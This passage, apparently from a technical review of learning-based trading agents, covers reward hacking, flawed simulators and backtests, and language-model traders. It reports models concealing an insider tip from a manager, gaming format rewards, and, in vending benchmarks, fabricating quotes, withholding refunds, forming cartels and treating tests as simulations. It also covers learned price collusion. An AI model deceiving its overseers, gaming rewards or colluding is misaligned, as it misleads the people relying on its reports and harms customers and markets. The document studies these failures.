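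The system aims to complete more orders and to reduce mark-outs, which measure how prices move after a trade. In Nasdaq's own simulation, the share of orders completed rose by 20.3% and mark-outs fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq adds these figures to claim a combined improvement of 31.7%, but the sum has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things.

Nasdaq finished introducing the system in the second quarter of 2024. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that chief executive Adena Friedman said trading volume in these orders had risen by 20% and their completion rate had improved by 20%. These are again Nasdaq's own figures. A shorter wait makes orders easier to complete, so the improvement doesn't show whether investors kept the same protection. Nasdaq's monthly reports on mark-outs are more relevant to protection.

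The Canadian bank RBC uses reinforcement learning to execute clients' orders. It launched its system, Aiden, in autumn 2020 after five years of experiments with deep learning, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC’s Aiden project* (2021). RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes the task as trading a given amount within a set time while minimising the loss relative to a benchmark.

Slides by Taylor, from the University of Alberta, describe a reward based on the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by size. An agent's own trades affect this benchmark. Suppose the price is $50 when a sell order arrives. The seller accounts for half the volume and receives $49.50 a share on average, while the rest of the market averages $49.60. The benchmark is $49.55, so the seller appears to have lost only 5 cents a share, but the shortfall from the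 arrival price is 50 cents.

A later version, Aiden Arrival, uses the arrival price as its benchmark, which the agent's trades cannot change. In RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival*, the bank says the system uses more than 300 inputs to reduce losses against this benchmark. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products. The bank's statements are not independent evidence of how much clients save.

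In both companies' systems, people still decide what to buy or sell, and the learned policy controls a narrow part of the process. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) did not expect autonomous agents to take over their work soon, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. The traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an agent that chooses its own trades could do far more damage than one that adjusts a timer by half a millisecond.

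## Exploited rewards and simulators

A trading agent can go wrong even without rivals in the market. Its reward may favour behaviour that the designer would reject, or its simulator may allow profits that would be impossible in a real market.

### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out when a written reward leaves room for hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected cumulative reward of policy π under the written reward, and J₂(π) its expected cumulative reward under the one the designer really wants. The two rewards are hackable if the agent could choose policies π and π′ such that

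J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the agent's score and makes the designer worse off.

Profit in a one-year backtest is a measurable proxy for the future profit an investor cares about. In a constructed example, one policy has memorised last year's turning points. It earned 60% in the backtest, but its expected profit next year is zero. Another policy holds an index fund, which earned 8% last year and has an expected profit of 5% next year. The backtest ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues define hackability for two rewards in the same environment, whereas next year's market differs from last year's. Their definition still makes sense here because it needs only two rankings of the same policies, but their theorems may not apply.

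Those theorems show how hard it is to write an unhackable proxy. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. To see why, suppose the best policy scores 10 under both rewards, the worst scores 0 under both, and a third scores 6 under one and 4 under the other. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the best and worst policies averages 5 under both rewards, which is worse than the third policy under one reward and better under the other.

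If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a proxy reward can be both useful and unhackable. Even a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, because training may never reach a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with hand-written proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition that compares the agent with a base policy. Under this definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. For an investor, a natural base policy is to buy and hold.

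### Penalties that make inaction optimal

A designer who wants a cautious agent may weight losses more heavily than gains. In a hypothetical example, a trade gains $1 60% of the time and otherwise loses $1, so it earns $0.20 on average. If losses count double in the reward, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the best policy is never to trade. The agent would trade only if the weight on losses were below 1.5.

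*JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), which presents a fast simulator for high-frequency trading, reports a similar outcome. Its market makers trained on 2024 order-book data for Amazon shares. One of their rewards was the dampened reward described earlier, which counts inventory losses in full but reduces gains. The agents learned to trade very rarely, and an extra inventory penalty made them trade even less. They still lost about 0.2 ticks on average, where a tick is the smallest possible price change.

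The paper suggests that never trading is optimal because the reward isn't divided by the volume traded. The simulator probably contributed too. It cancelled the agent's orders at every step, so the agent kept losing its place in the queue of orders at the same price. If every available trade loses money on average, never trading is also the best policy when the reward is plain profit.

Penalties don't always cause inaction. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, the agent without penalties nearly stopped trading, while the penalised agent generally offered narrower spreads.

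### Profit rewards that favour extreme leverage

A reward equal to expected profit has the opposite problem of favouring extreme positions, as in the repeated 60% bet. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss that also appears in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023). The agent stakes a fraction of its wealth, gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails.

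Betting everything raises expected wealth by 5% a round. After 100 rounds, an agent that started with $100 has a mean wealth of $13,150 but a median wealth of $0.52.

PPO agents trained on this game lost less than they would have by staking everything, but they still tended to end with less than they started with. *Trade-R1* (2026) raises a related concern that rewarding language-model traders only for realised profit can encourage them to exploit volatility.

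The agents in the coin toss couldn't borrow. Borrowing can widen the gap between average and typical results further. In a constructed example, a stock has an expected return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, and borrowing is free. An agent that continually adjusts its holdings to keep them at five times its wealth has expected growth of about 28% a year, but its median wealth falls by about 22% a year. Without a limit on leverage, the agent would always prefer a larger position.

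A simulator that resets negative account balances to zero can make leverage look profitable even when the underlying bet has an average return of zero. Suppose an agent with $100 holds $1,000 of a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall by 15%. The agent gains or loses $150, but the simulator records a loss of only $100, so the bet appears to earn $25 on average. Saidd's currency simulator guards against such errors by closing positions when the account no longer has enough money to support them.

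### Missing costs and impossible trades

A simulator that leaves out trading costs can favour the wrong policy even when it uses real prices. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained 50 PPO agents on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023. They then added a rule that sometimes overrode an agent's decision to keep its position and made the agent hold a new position for an hour. They chose the rule's settings using 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data.

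Before costs, the agents with the added rule earned on average 0.04 percentage points a day less than the original ones. After a charge of 0.015% per unit traded, they did 1.35 points a day better, because they traded about 92 fewer units a day. The original agents therefore rank higher on profit before costs but lower on profit after costs, and this kind of reversal is what makes a reward hackable. The result doesn't show that either version made money, and Zeng and colleagues point out that never trading would have earned zero.

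A simulator may also fill orders at prices that the agent couldn't get in a real market. Suppose buyers offer $99.99 for a share and sellers ask $100.01. The last recorded trade could be at either price, depending on whether the seller or the buyer was in a hurry. If the simulator lets the agent trade at the last recorded price, the agent can buy at $99.99, wait for a trade at $100.01 and sell. It gains 2 cents a share without predicting anything. A real trader in a hurry would buy at $100.01 and sell at $99.99, losing 2 cents a share. If the simulator also accepts orders of any size, the agent can make $20,000 each time by trading a million shares.

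That example is constructed, but Abbade and Costa's comparison of cost models showed that the treatment of large orders can strongly affect what an agent learns.

### Future data in the backtest

An agent that sees future prices can earn high simulated returns without any skill. This often happens because of a timing mistake. Suppose the state includes today's closing price, but the simulator lets the agent trade at today's opening price. If a share rises or falls by 1% each day at random, the agent can always choose the winning side and turn $100 into about $1,227 in a year of 252 trading days, even though the reward is correct.

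Saidd prevents this by fixing the order of events. The agent sees data up to the close of one hour, trades at the opening price of the next, and receives a reward based on that hour's closing price. A subtler leak can occur when designers rescale the inputs using averages from the whole dataset, including the test period. Saidd calculates these averages from the training data only.

Future information can also enter a backtest through a rule the designer sets by hand. Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how to avoid misleading backtests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*. Their agents sold everything when a volatility index passed a threshold of about 90. The researchers set this threshold to the index's average during two crashes in the test period, which no investor could have known in advance. Every learned agent used the rule, so it affects comparisons between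 them less than comparisons with the market.

### Overfitted backtests

Even a backtest with correct costs and timing is a noisy measure of skill. Because a one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, a strategy with no skill has about a 0.07% chance of scoring above 3.2. Among 1,000 such strategies, if they are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one scores above 3.2, and the expected best score is also about 3.2. The table gives the expected best annual Sharpe ratio when no strategy has any skill.

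| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Similar strategies count as fewer independent attempts, so 1,000 small variations on one idea would produce a lower maximum than 1,000 unrelated strategies. But reinforcement learning compares many policies within a single training run, and the designer may then try many settings.

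Choosing the strategy with the best backtest optimises a noisy proxy for skill. Suppose the 1,000 strategies do differ in skill, with true Sharpe ratios spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best one-year score would be about 3.4, but the winner's expected true Sharpe ratio would be only 0.28. That is better than a random pick, but an investor who switched to the winner from an index fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 would be worse off on average.

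Gort and colleagues tried to detect this problem before testing their agents. They used five-minute prices of ten cryptocurrencies from February to April 2022 and tried 50 combinations of settings for each agent. They recorded the returns on data held back from training, split these returns into 14 slices and divided the slices into two halves in every possible way. For each division, they found the best settings in one half and checked how those settings ranked in the other.

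The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of divisions in which the winner from one half ranks below the median in the other. If good results were pure luck, it would be about 50%. Gort and colleagues rejected any agent whose estimated probability was 10% or more, then tested all the agents, including the rejected ones, in May and June 2022.

| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Test return |
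|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, their method | 8.0% | Keep | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold validation | 7.9% | Keep | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Keep | −59.1% |
| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |

A portfolio with equal amounts of each currency lost 47.8%. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned more, but two of the three agents they kept lost more than one they rejected. Five agents tested in one two-month crash are too few to validate the method. The estimate also compares each agent's settings only with one another, so an agent can pass when all of its settings are bad. Because the estimate uses only data from before the crash, it can't show how an agent would perform in a very different market.

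### Separating a bad reward from bad training

When an agent behaves badly, the designer can compare its policy with the optimal policy for the reward as written. If the optimal policy behaves just as badly, the reward or the simulator needs fixing. If the optimal policy behaves well and scores higher than the agent, the agent needs better training.

The grid world in *Q-Learning Lab*, where the trained agent headed for the pits, is small enough to calculate this exactly. Reaching the goal takes eight steps and earns 10, while the nearest pit is four steps away. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. The values of the two routes at the start are

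goal: 0.95⁷·10 − 0.60 = 6.38

pit: 0.95³·R − 0.29

where R is the reward for falling into the pit. The pit is worth 4.00 at R = 5, the case of poor training, and 16.86 at R = 20, the case of a bad reward. Training failed at R = 5 because the pit is closer and ends the episode, which kept the agent from learning what the goal was worth. The best policy changes at R = 7.774. Without discounting it would change at 9.6, so a shorter horizon makes it easier to misspecify this reward by accident.

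*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies one of the few trading problems with a known solution. A broker takes orders from clients, including one with private information, and trades in the market to manage the resulting inventory. The optimal policy scored 0.13, while PPO averaged −7.06 after four million training steps. Because the researchers had checked that the rewards matched the intended objective, the fault lay in the training.

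PPO's value estimates were part of the problem. When Wong and Campajola compared pairs of nearby actions, the estimates ranked the better one higher only 51.7% of the time. Shaping the reward with the exact optimal value function didn't reliably help, although in theory it lets even a myopic agent choose correctly. The shaped reward is right on average, but individual rewards contain noise, and shaping made them about 75% more variable. Multiplying every reward by 100 made the results worse in all five runs, even though it left the optimal policy unchanged.

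Inaction can come from the same kind of failure. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) considers agents that sell solar power before delivery. The usual reward includes a large amount that trading can't change, which can hide the gains from good trades and lead agents to stop trading. Subtracting the result of never trading removes this amount without changing the optimal policy. The original reward therefore made a better policy harder to learn, but didn't favour inaction.

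An inactive agent may also be right, because percentage trading costs make some trades not worth making. Agents in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (2020) accurately learned the zones in which the optimal policy doesn't trade.

The optimal policy is a fair standard only if it uses the same information as the agent. In a simulated market, Zeng and colleagues compared 50 agents that saw only the latest noisy signal with a policy that used the whole history. Judged against that policy, 49 of the agents missed too many worthwhile trades. The number fell to 38 when the comparison accounted for the agents' limited information.

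Comparing single actions can also mislead. Using the new rule at every step improved all 50 agents, but almost all of the trades that seemed worthwhile would have hurt an agent that made just one and then returned to its old policy. A trade may be profitable only if the agent holds the position long enough, and the old policy might close it too soon.

In real markets, where the optimal policy is unknown, the designer can score a simple policy they would accept, using the agent's reward and simulator. If it scores higher than the agent, training has not found the optimal policy, though that policy could still be bad. If the agent scores higher through behaviour the designer would reject, the reward or the simulator is flawed. Running both policies again with realistic costs and order fills can help show which.

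## Language models trained or instructed to trade

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a company's news and accounts, it can write an analysis that ends with a decision to buy or sell. Its objective comes partly from the rewards used in training and partly from a written prompt. A prompt such as "maximise quarterly returns" contains no discount factor, so the time horizon depends on how the model responds to its wording.

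Unlike a table of Q-values, a language model also gives reasons for its trades. Those reasons may not be what produced the trades, so they may not make the model easier to check. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), two models played a guessing game in which random sampling determined their choice. When asked afterwards to explain the choice, the models gave reasons that fitted whatever had been sampled.

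### How Trading-R1 learns to rate shares

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to rate 12 large American companies and two index funds. The input for one share on one day is 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and includes news, price indicators, company accounts, analysts' ratings, trades by company insiders and economic statistics. The model writes an investment case and ends with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy.

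To decide which rating was correct, the researchers smoothed the share price and took its return over the next 3, 7 and 15 days. They divided each return by its recent volatility and combined the results into one score, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For each share, the 15% of days with the highest scores were labelled strong buys, the next 32% buys, then 38% holds, 12% sells and 3% strong sells.

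These windows set the agent's horizon, which averages about seven days, so a purchase that loses money for three weeks and then becomes profitable counts as a mistake. The discount factor γ has no effect because the task is a contextual bandit with a single reward for each answer.

However, the published pseudocode calculates returns over the previous 3, 7 and 15 days. If the training program did the same, the model learned to label a trend already visible in its input instead of forecasting.

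Training covers the structure of the investment case, then its evidence, then the decision. At each stage the model first imitates examples and then learns by reinforcement. To produce the reasoning in the examples, the researchers took recommendations from OpenAI models that don't reveal their full reasoning and had other models write an argument leading to each one. The examples therefore teach the model to write a plausible case for a recommendation that has already been made.

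In the reinforcement stages, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward r with the rest:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely.

The decision reward is 1 for the correct rating, 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength, and as low as −2.25 for a serious error. Xiao and colleagues wanted to penalize false buy signals more than false sell signals. But they label the rows of their reward table as predictions, and if that label is correct, the table does the opposite. A "strong buy" on a strong-sell day scores −2.00, while a "strong sell" on a strong-buy day scores −2.25.

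The labelling even changes the best policy for a model that can't forecast. With predictions in the rows, always answering "buy" earns −0.06 on average and always answering "hold" earns −0.33. With rows and columns swapped, "hold" is slightly better, at −0.175 against −0.188 for "buy".

The first version, Trading-R0, rewarded both format and market results from the start. It sometimes produced cases with clean headings and balanced sections whose analysis was nonsense or missing. This is reward hacking, since the model earned reward for the format even when the analysis was bad.

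Xiao and colleagues tested the final version on five companies and an S&P 500 fund from June to August 2024. The table shows the average of the six returns they report.

| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI | 3.2% |
| Trading-R1, imitation only | 1.8% |
| Trading-R1, reinforcement only | 1.5% |
| Qwen-4B without this training | −1.1% |

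The full training did better than either half alone. But an annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2, so luck could explain the differences. The comparison also leaves out a buy-and-hold strategy.

Language models add a new way for future data to enter a backtest, because their training text may describe what happened after the test period. Xiao and colleagues left the three test months out of their training data but included later data, up to May 2025, so the model could have learned how the tested companies fared afterward.

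### Why profit is a noisy grade for reasoning

*Trade-R1* describes a similar system that chooses Chinese shares. Its model, Qwen3-8B, reads about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and commentary, then writes its reasoning and a short list of shares. The basic reward is the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and 0.30% for trading costs. The deduction for costs has no effect when this is the whole reward, because it is the same for every portfolio and GRPO subtracts the group average.

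Each prompt also assigns one of 15 investment styles. One style is to invest in troubled companies with new managers, which may take years to pay off. But the reward arrives after ten days, so training reinforces whatever does well over that period, even when the assigned style calls for a longer horizon.

A ten-day return is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good. If a sound analysis adds 0.5% to a return with a standard deviation of 5%, a portfolio based on it will beat an equally volatile one without it only about 53% of the time, assuming their returns are independent. More comparisons would average out the luck, but the year of training data contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods, and having the model write more answers for the same days doesn't create new market outcomes.

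The model can therefore earn a high reward by learning the names of shares that happened to rise. This reward favours volatile shares. Among 100 independent shares with no expected gain, the best will rise by about 25% if the standard deviation is 10%, and by about 100% if it is 40%. The reward does not penalise the extra risk. The researchers call the resulting models "momentum machines" that memorise past winners and generate justifications for them.

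### Checking the reasons against the evidence

*Trade-R1* addresses this by making the reward depend on the reasoning. A program finds passages in the input that mention the chosen shares and keeps the most relevant ones. A second language model then scores three things: whether these passages support the reasoning, whether the reasoning leads to the decision, and whether the passages support the decision. The average of these scores, s, lies between 0 and 1.

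The researchers tested two ways of using s:

fixed reward: r + 2s

dynamic reward: r·(0.5 + s) for a gain, and r·(2 − s) for a loss

Under the dynamic reward, a 4% gain counts as 6 if the reasoning gets a perfect score and as 2 if it scores zero. A 4% loss counts as −4 with a perfect score and −8 with a score of zero.

Simply multiplying r by s would let a badly argued loss count as zero. When the researchers tried this, reasoning scores averaged 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. They conclude that the model learned to escape penalties by reasoning badly. But the model couldn't see the outcomes in advance, and the gap may exist because poorly supported choices lose more often.

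The dynamic reward discourages lucky bets with poor reasons, but as a side effect it adds a bonus for volatile bets with good ones, because it magnifies gains more than losses when s is above 0.75. For example, a perfectly argued bet that gains or loses 10% with equal probability has an expected reward of (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5, although its expected profit is zero.

The researchers trained the models only on Chinese data and tested them in China and the United States from July to October 2025. Results for the Qwen3-8B versions are averages of five runs.

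| Version | China: return | China: reasoning score | US: return | US: reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | | 10.4% | |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on profit alone halved the reasoning score in China and raised the measured rate of hallucinations (invented claims) from 2% to 23%. This is good evidence that rewarding only profit can damage a model's reasoning. With the dynamic reward, the hallucination rate was 0.1%, but the improvement is harder to interpret because training rewarded the same score that the researchers report. They also do not establish whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

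The financial benefit is much less clear. In China, the version trained on the dynamic reward earned only 0.1 percentage points more than the version trained on profit alone, far less than the variation between runs. In the United States, all three trained versions earned less than the untrained model. The index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained version in both markets, at 3.31 against at most 3.07 in China and 2.42 against at most 1.95 in the United States.

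### Trading on a tip and hiding it

Many language-model traders receive their goal only in a prompt. The best-known test of what can go wrong is a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, which Shkolnikov describes and partly rebuilds. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional company under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and later had to report its trade to its manager.

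GPT-4 used the tip and then avoided disclosing it, although the prompt didn't tell it to lie. How often it traded on the tip depended heavily on whether the instructions stressed profit or strongly discouraged such behaviour. The researchers measured deception only in runs where the model had made the trade, so any concealment rate from this experiment is a share of those runs, not of all runs.

Shkolnikov rebuilt the second half of the experiment in 2026 with two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In this version, the agent has already traded, and someone asks whether it received non-public information before trading. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before random sampling selected an answer.

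Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that the chance to mislead someone affected the answer. The size of the effect also depended on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 points with negative phrasing.

In another test, the agent was instructed to maximise quarterly returns. Taken literally, this gives it a horizon of three months, so a quick gain from a merger tip counts but a fine two years later doesn't. The instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the gains. The preference also rose by 3 points when hiding the tip forfeited the gains, although a model simply pursuing returns should have become less inclined to hide it. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4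 points respectively in the same two conditions. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not do well enough on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs.

Telling the agent exactly how to mislead its manager had a larger effect, raising concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with giving it only a motive. Shkolnikov argues that such experiments can't show that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, because the role and the goal come from the prompt. That seems right, but a firm that relies on a false report suffers the same harm wherever the objective came from. The new experiment also doesn't test how often today's models would make the illegal trade.

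### A business judged on its final balance

A longer test uses a vending machine instead of a stock portfolio, and the agent must still spend money on inventory now to earn more later. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether language models could run this simple business over a long period, and found that performance often deteriorated. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, scores models in *Vending-Bench 2* by their bank balance after one simulated year. Models start with $500, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515.

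This goal implies a one-year horizon with γ = 1, so nothing after the last day counts. Towards the end, the best policy is to stop restocking and ignore customers' goodwill. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real office shop run by one of the company's Claude models. The published part of the model's prompt includes an instruction to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That wording sets no end date, so it gives the agent more reason to keep customers happy.

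A long horizon helps only if the simulator includes the later consequences of the agent's actions. A refund costs money today but may bring the customer back. If customers in the simulator keep buying whether or not they get refunds, refusing every refund earns the most at any horizon.

Several models can also compete in an arena, where they run vending machines at the same location and may email each other. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. It also made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals.

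OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds. According to TechFeed, it finished with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5. A model could therefore win without refusing refunds, though the result doesn't show that paying them helped.

Other models show no simple link between misconduct and profit either. Futurism reports that an earlier Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that its successor colluded less and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found more misconduct without higher profits. In a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would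 arise by chance about 10% of the time.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when running alone, while Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

The misconduct has also appeared outside one company's tests. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the researchers Jung and Soltes recorded conduct ranging from questionable to potentially criminal in a simulated vending business. Their agents worked alone in some experiments and in groups of four in others.

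All of these tests show how models respond to a written goal. Andon Labs suggests that training environments make bad behaviour more likely by rewarding it, but the tests can't confirm this because they don't vary the training.

### From simulations to real money

An agent may behave differently when it can tell it is in a simulation. When Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, it reasoned in part that customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the later Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's paper. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

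An agent that recognises a test could be more likely to misbehave, because nobody gets hurt, or less likely, because someone may be watching. The rate of misconduct in a simulation could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among deployed agents. A simulator may also leave out the auditors, courts and customers with long memories that real businesses face. Final balances add little information about any of this because, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out, they reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

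Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids some of these problems by having models run real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, but would have done better by spending nothing. A new business can rarely earn back its starting costs in 77 hours, so a contest this short favours inaction, just as a one-day horizon rules out a slow but profitable trade.

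Live trading contests between language models test them on prices that nobody could have known in advance, but short contests can't distinguish skill from luck. If six models with no skill traded independently for two weeks, the best would have an expected annualised Sharpe ratio above 6. Counting trades instead of days helps only if the trades are independent, and many are not when a model holds several cryptocurrencies that rise and fall together. A model that is right 53% of the time needs about 1,100 independent trades for its accuracy to be two standard errors above 50%.

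## Collusion and price manipulation by learning traders

Some of the language models that ran vending machines formed cartels, which they could arrange by email. Trading agents can reach cartel-like profits without exchanging messages. Their owners may see nothing wrong with this, because the agents were trained to earn profit and are earning more of it, while other people in the market bear the cost.

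Patience can make such behaviour more likely. An agent that cares about later rounds has something to lose by competing hard today.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two traders meet in the same market every day. Each earns 8 a day if both compete and 10 if both hold back. A trader who competes while the other holds back earns 15 that day, but the other responds by competing every day after that.

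Write D for the profit from deviating (15), C for the collusive profit (10) and N for the competitive profit (8). Holding back every day is worth C/(1 − γ). Deviating is worth D today and N on every later day, so holding back pays if

C/(1 − γ) ≥ D + γ·N/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to

γ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With these profits, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. At γ = 0.5, holding back is worth 20 and deviating is worth 23. At γ = 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and deviating is worth 167. The threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of three and a half days, far shorter than that of most trading agents.

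A shorter punishment requires more patience. If the other trader competes for three days and then goes back to cooperating, the threshold rises to about 0.91. A two-day punishment never works here, because it costs the deviator at most 4 and deviating gains 5. The threat also fails if both traders know which day is the last. Nobody can punish a deviation on the final day, so both compete then. Since they will compete on the final day regardless, a deviation the day before also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

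Traders in financial markets usually can't see each other's orders, so they have to infer what others are doing from the price. Under a price-trigger strategy, a trader holds back while the price moves by a normal amount and competes hard after it moves further. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described such strategies in 1984.

Random orders from other people can set off the punishment by accident. Let q₀ be the chance of this when both traders hold back, and q₁ the chance of punishment after a deviation. If the punishment is permanent, holding back pays when

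γ ≥ (D − C) / [ (1 − q₀)·(D − C) + (q₁ − q₀)·(C − N) ]

If q₀ is 5% and q₁ is 90%, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.78. If they are 20% and 50%, the threshold is 1.09, so even a perfectly patient trader would deviate. This kind of collusion therefore requires that each trader can infer from prices what the other did.

### Two informed traders in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents find such strategies on their own. Earlier experiments had found that Q-learning programs that set the prices of goods could learn to keep those prices high. In a financial market, agents instead choose how much to trade, and the price depends on everyone's orders.

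Each round of the simulation has a new asset, which pays out its value at the end of the round. Two speculators know this value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep its inventory small and the price close to the asset's value.

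A speculator's reward is its order size multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and its price. A speculator that holds back buys less on good news, so the price rises less and each share earns more.

In the main version of the market, each share bought raises the price by about $0.002. Suppose an asset is worth $1 more than average, and ignore the noise traders. The model's formulas then give these outcomes:

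| | Shares bought by each | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | $0.67 | $55.60 |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 |
| One deviates from the cartel | 188 and 125 | $0.63 | $70.30 and $46.90 |

If every round were like this one, and each speculator could see the other's orders, sustaining the full cartel would require a γ of at least 0.53. Milder restraint would be easier to sustain. If each speculator bought 150 shares, each would earn $60, and γ would need to be only 0.22. Profits should therefore rise gradually as γ increases.

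Dou and colleagues gave each speculator its own Q-learning algorithm. Its state consisted of the previous round's price and asset value and the current asset value. Each algorithm chose among 15 order sizes and had no information about its rival or about how the market set prices. The main experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a learning rate α of 0.01. Early on, the agents mostly chose at random, and each tried every order size more than a million times before this exploration ended. A session ended only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

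### Punishing a large price movement

When noise traders placed only small orders, the agents' average profit was about 10% above the competitive level. That is about 75% of the way to the cartel level, because a cartel in this market earns only an eighth more than competing traders do.

To find out how the agents sustained this, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price after training with an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order did not change what the speculators did next. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both speculators traded more aggressively in the following round, by similar amounts in all three cases. They traded slightly more than usual for another round, then returned to their usual restraint.

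In a second test, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a single round. It earned more in that round, at its rival's expense. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

The most convincing test removed the previous round's price from the state, so the agents could no longer react to a price that had moved too far. Their extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the punishments sustained it, at least in this market.

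Q-learning agents learn to punish even though they can't reason about threats. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the agents learn. At first, each agent faces a rival that trades at random, and large orders earn the most. When exploration fades, both agents keep placing large orders, which move prices strongly, and the estimated value of large orders falls.

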